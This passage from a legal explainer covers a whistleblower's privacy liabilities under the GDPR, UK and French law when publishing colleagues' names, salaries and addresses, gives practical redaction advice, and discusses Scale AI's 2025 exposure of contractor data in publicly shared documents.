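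The third post listed the salaries of 600 named colleagues. If they had all agreed to publication, he would have a lawful ground for it in Europe, but any of them could later withdraw consent, and he would then normally have to delete that person's row. If he downloaded the list from the company's system, he would struggle to show that publishing the names was necessary, because he could have used departmental averages to prove that safety staff earn less. If he did this in London, he would probably also have committed the section 170 offence. He should be safe from that charge if colleagues had typed their own pay into a spreadsheet he created, because the company was never the controller of that spreadsheet.

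Arguing that pay is a matter of public debate would not help him much either. A Finnish magazine once published the taxable income of about 1.2 million people, taken from tax records. Finnish authorities banned it from publishing the data in bulk. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held that the ban did not violate the publisher's right to free expression, even though anyone in Finland could consult the records and the subject was of general interest.

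American and European law differ most on the 40 home addresses. If he had taken them from property records and added no comment, the engineers would have had a weak case in California. In Europe they would not need to prove that he meant to frighten anyone. He had no good reason to publish the addresses, so the engineers could ask the authority to order the addresses removed, and they could sue for any distress.

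Intent matters again if a European prosecutor brings criminal charges against a leaker. Since 2021, French law has allowed up to three years in prison for publishing details that identify or locate someone in order to expose them, their family or their property to a direct risk. Parliament passed the law after a man murdered Samuel Paty, a schoolteacher who had been identified in an online campaign.

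### Redacting names

A whistleblower can avoid many of these problems by removing names that the disclosure does not need. The executive's name should usually stay in, because the public needs to judge her decision. The testers can become "Tester A" and "Tester B" throughout, so that readers can still see who raised the alarm and who replied. Courts consider whether a publisher could have reduced the intrusion, so visible redaction also helps the whistleblower show that he took his colleagues' privacy seriously.

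Deleting names does not always make people anonymous. Colleagues will recognise "the only biosecurity tester in the Zurich office", and the GDPR covers people whom others can identify indirectly. Phone numbers, profile pictures and unusual job titles can also identify someone. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. Documents can also contain hidden comments and an edit history, which might expose the whistleblower as well as the testers.

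Lermen and colleagues showed that AI agents can identify many pseudonymous forum users from what they write, and a long chat log could contain similar clues. British law makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the controller who removed the identifiers. The law allows public-interest defences, and it will not stop an anonymous user in another country.

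How much to redact depends on who receives the document. Newspaper readers do not need the testers' names, but a regulator may need them to interview the testers as witnesses, and can keep them confidential. An employee could therefore send the regulator a fuller version than she gives a reporter. The reporter may want to see the original to check that it is genuine, but showing it to him is also a disclosure, so she would need to justify that too.

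### When the company exposes its own workers

Workers' details can also become public without a leaker. Scale AI, an American company, pays large numbers of contractors to write and check training material for AI developers. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, a system one contractor called "incredibly janky". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the journalists reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of which strangers could also edit.

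Business Insider found spreadsheets among the files that listed contractors' private email addresses, recorded disputes over their pay, and marked some of them as suspected cheats. Scale AI said it was investigating, and it disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

The Morrisons ruling would not help a company in this position. The people who made the documents accessible seem to have been trying to get work done quickly, not pursuing a grudge, so the company, as the data controller, would be responsible for their actions.

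Under the GDPR, a controller must protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. If unauthorised people may have gained access, it has further duties:

1. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
2. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must normally tell them without undue delay.

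If a company publicly labels a contractor a cheat, the contractor could lose other work, so the company would find it hard to argue that the breach posed no risk. The Whistleblower Directive also protects staff who notice open spreadsheets like these and report them to the authority, because privacy is one of the fields it covers.

It is uncertain whether the GDPR applied to Scale AI's spreadsheets. It would have applied if they were part of a European office's work. It might also have covered data about contractors living in the EU, because rating people's work and flagging suspected cheating looks like monitoring their behaviour. No European regulator appears to have announced any action over the exposure. California's breach-notification law mostly covers names combined with more sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers, so email addresses and performance ratings alone would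 probably not trigger it.

The European rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, and have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. Member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026. They want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so a name and job title would still count as personal data. They must now negotiate a final text with the European Parliament.
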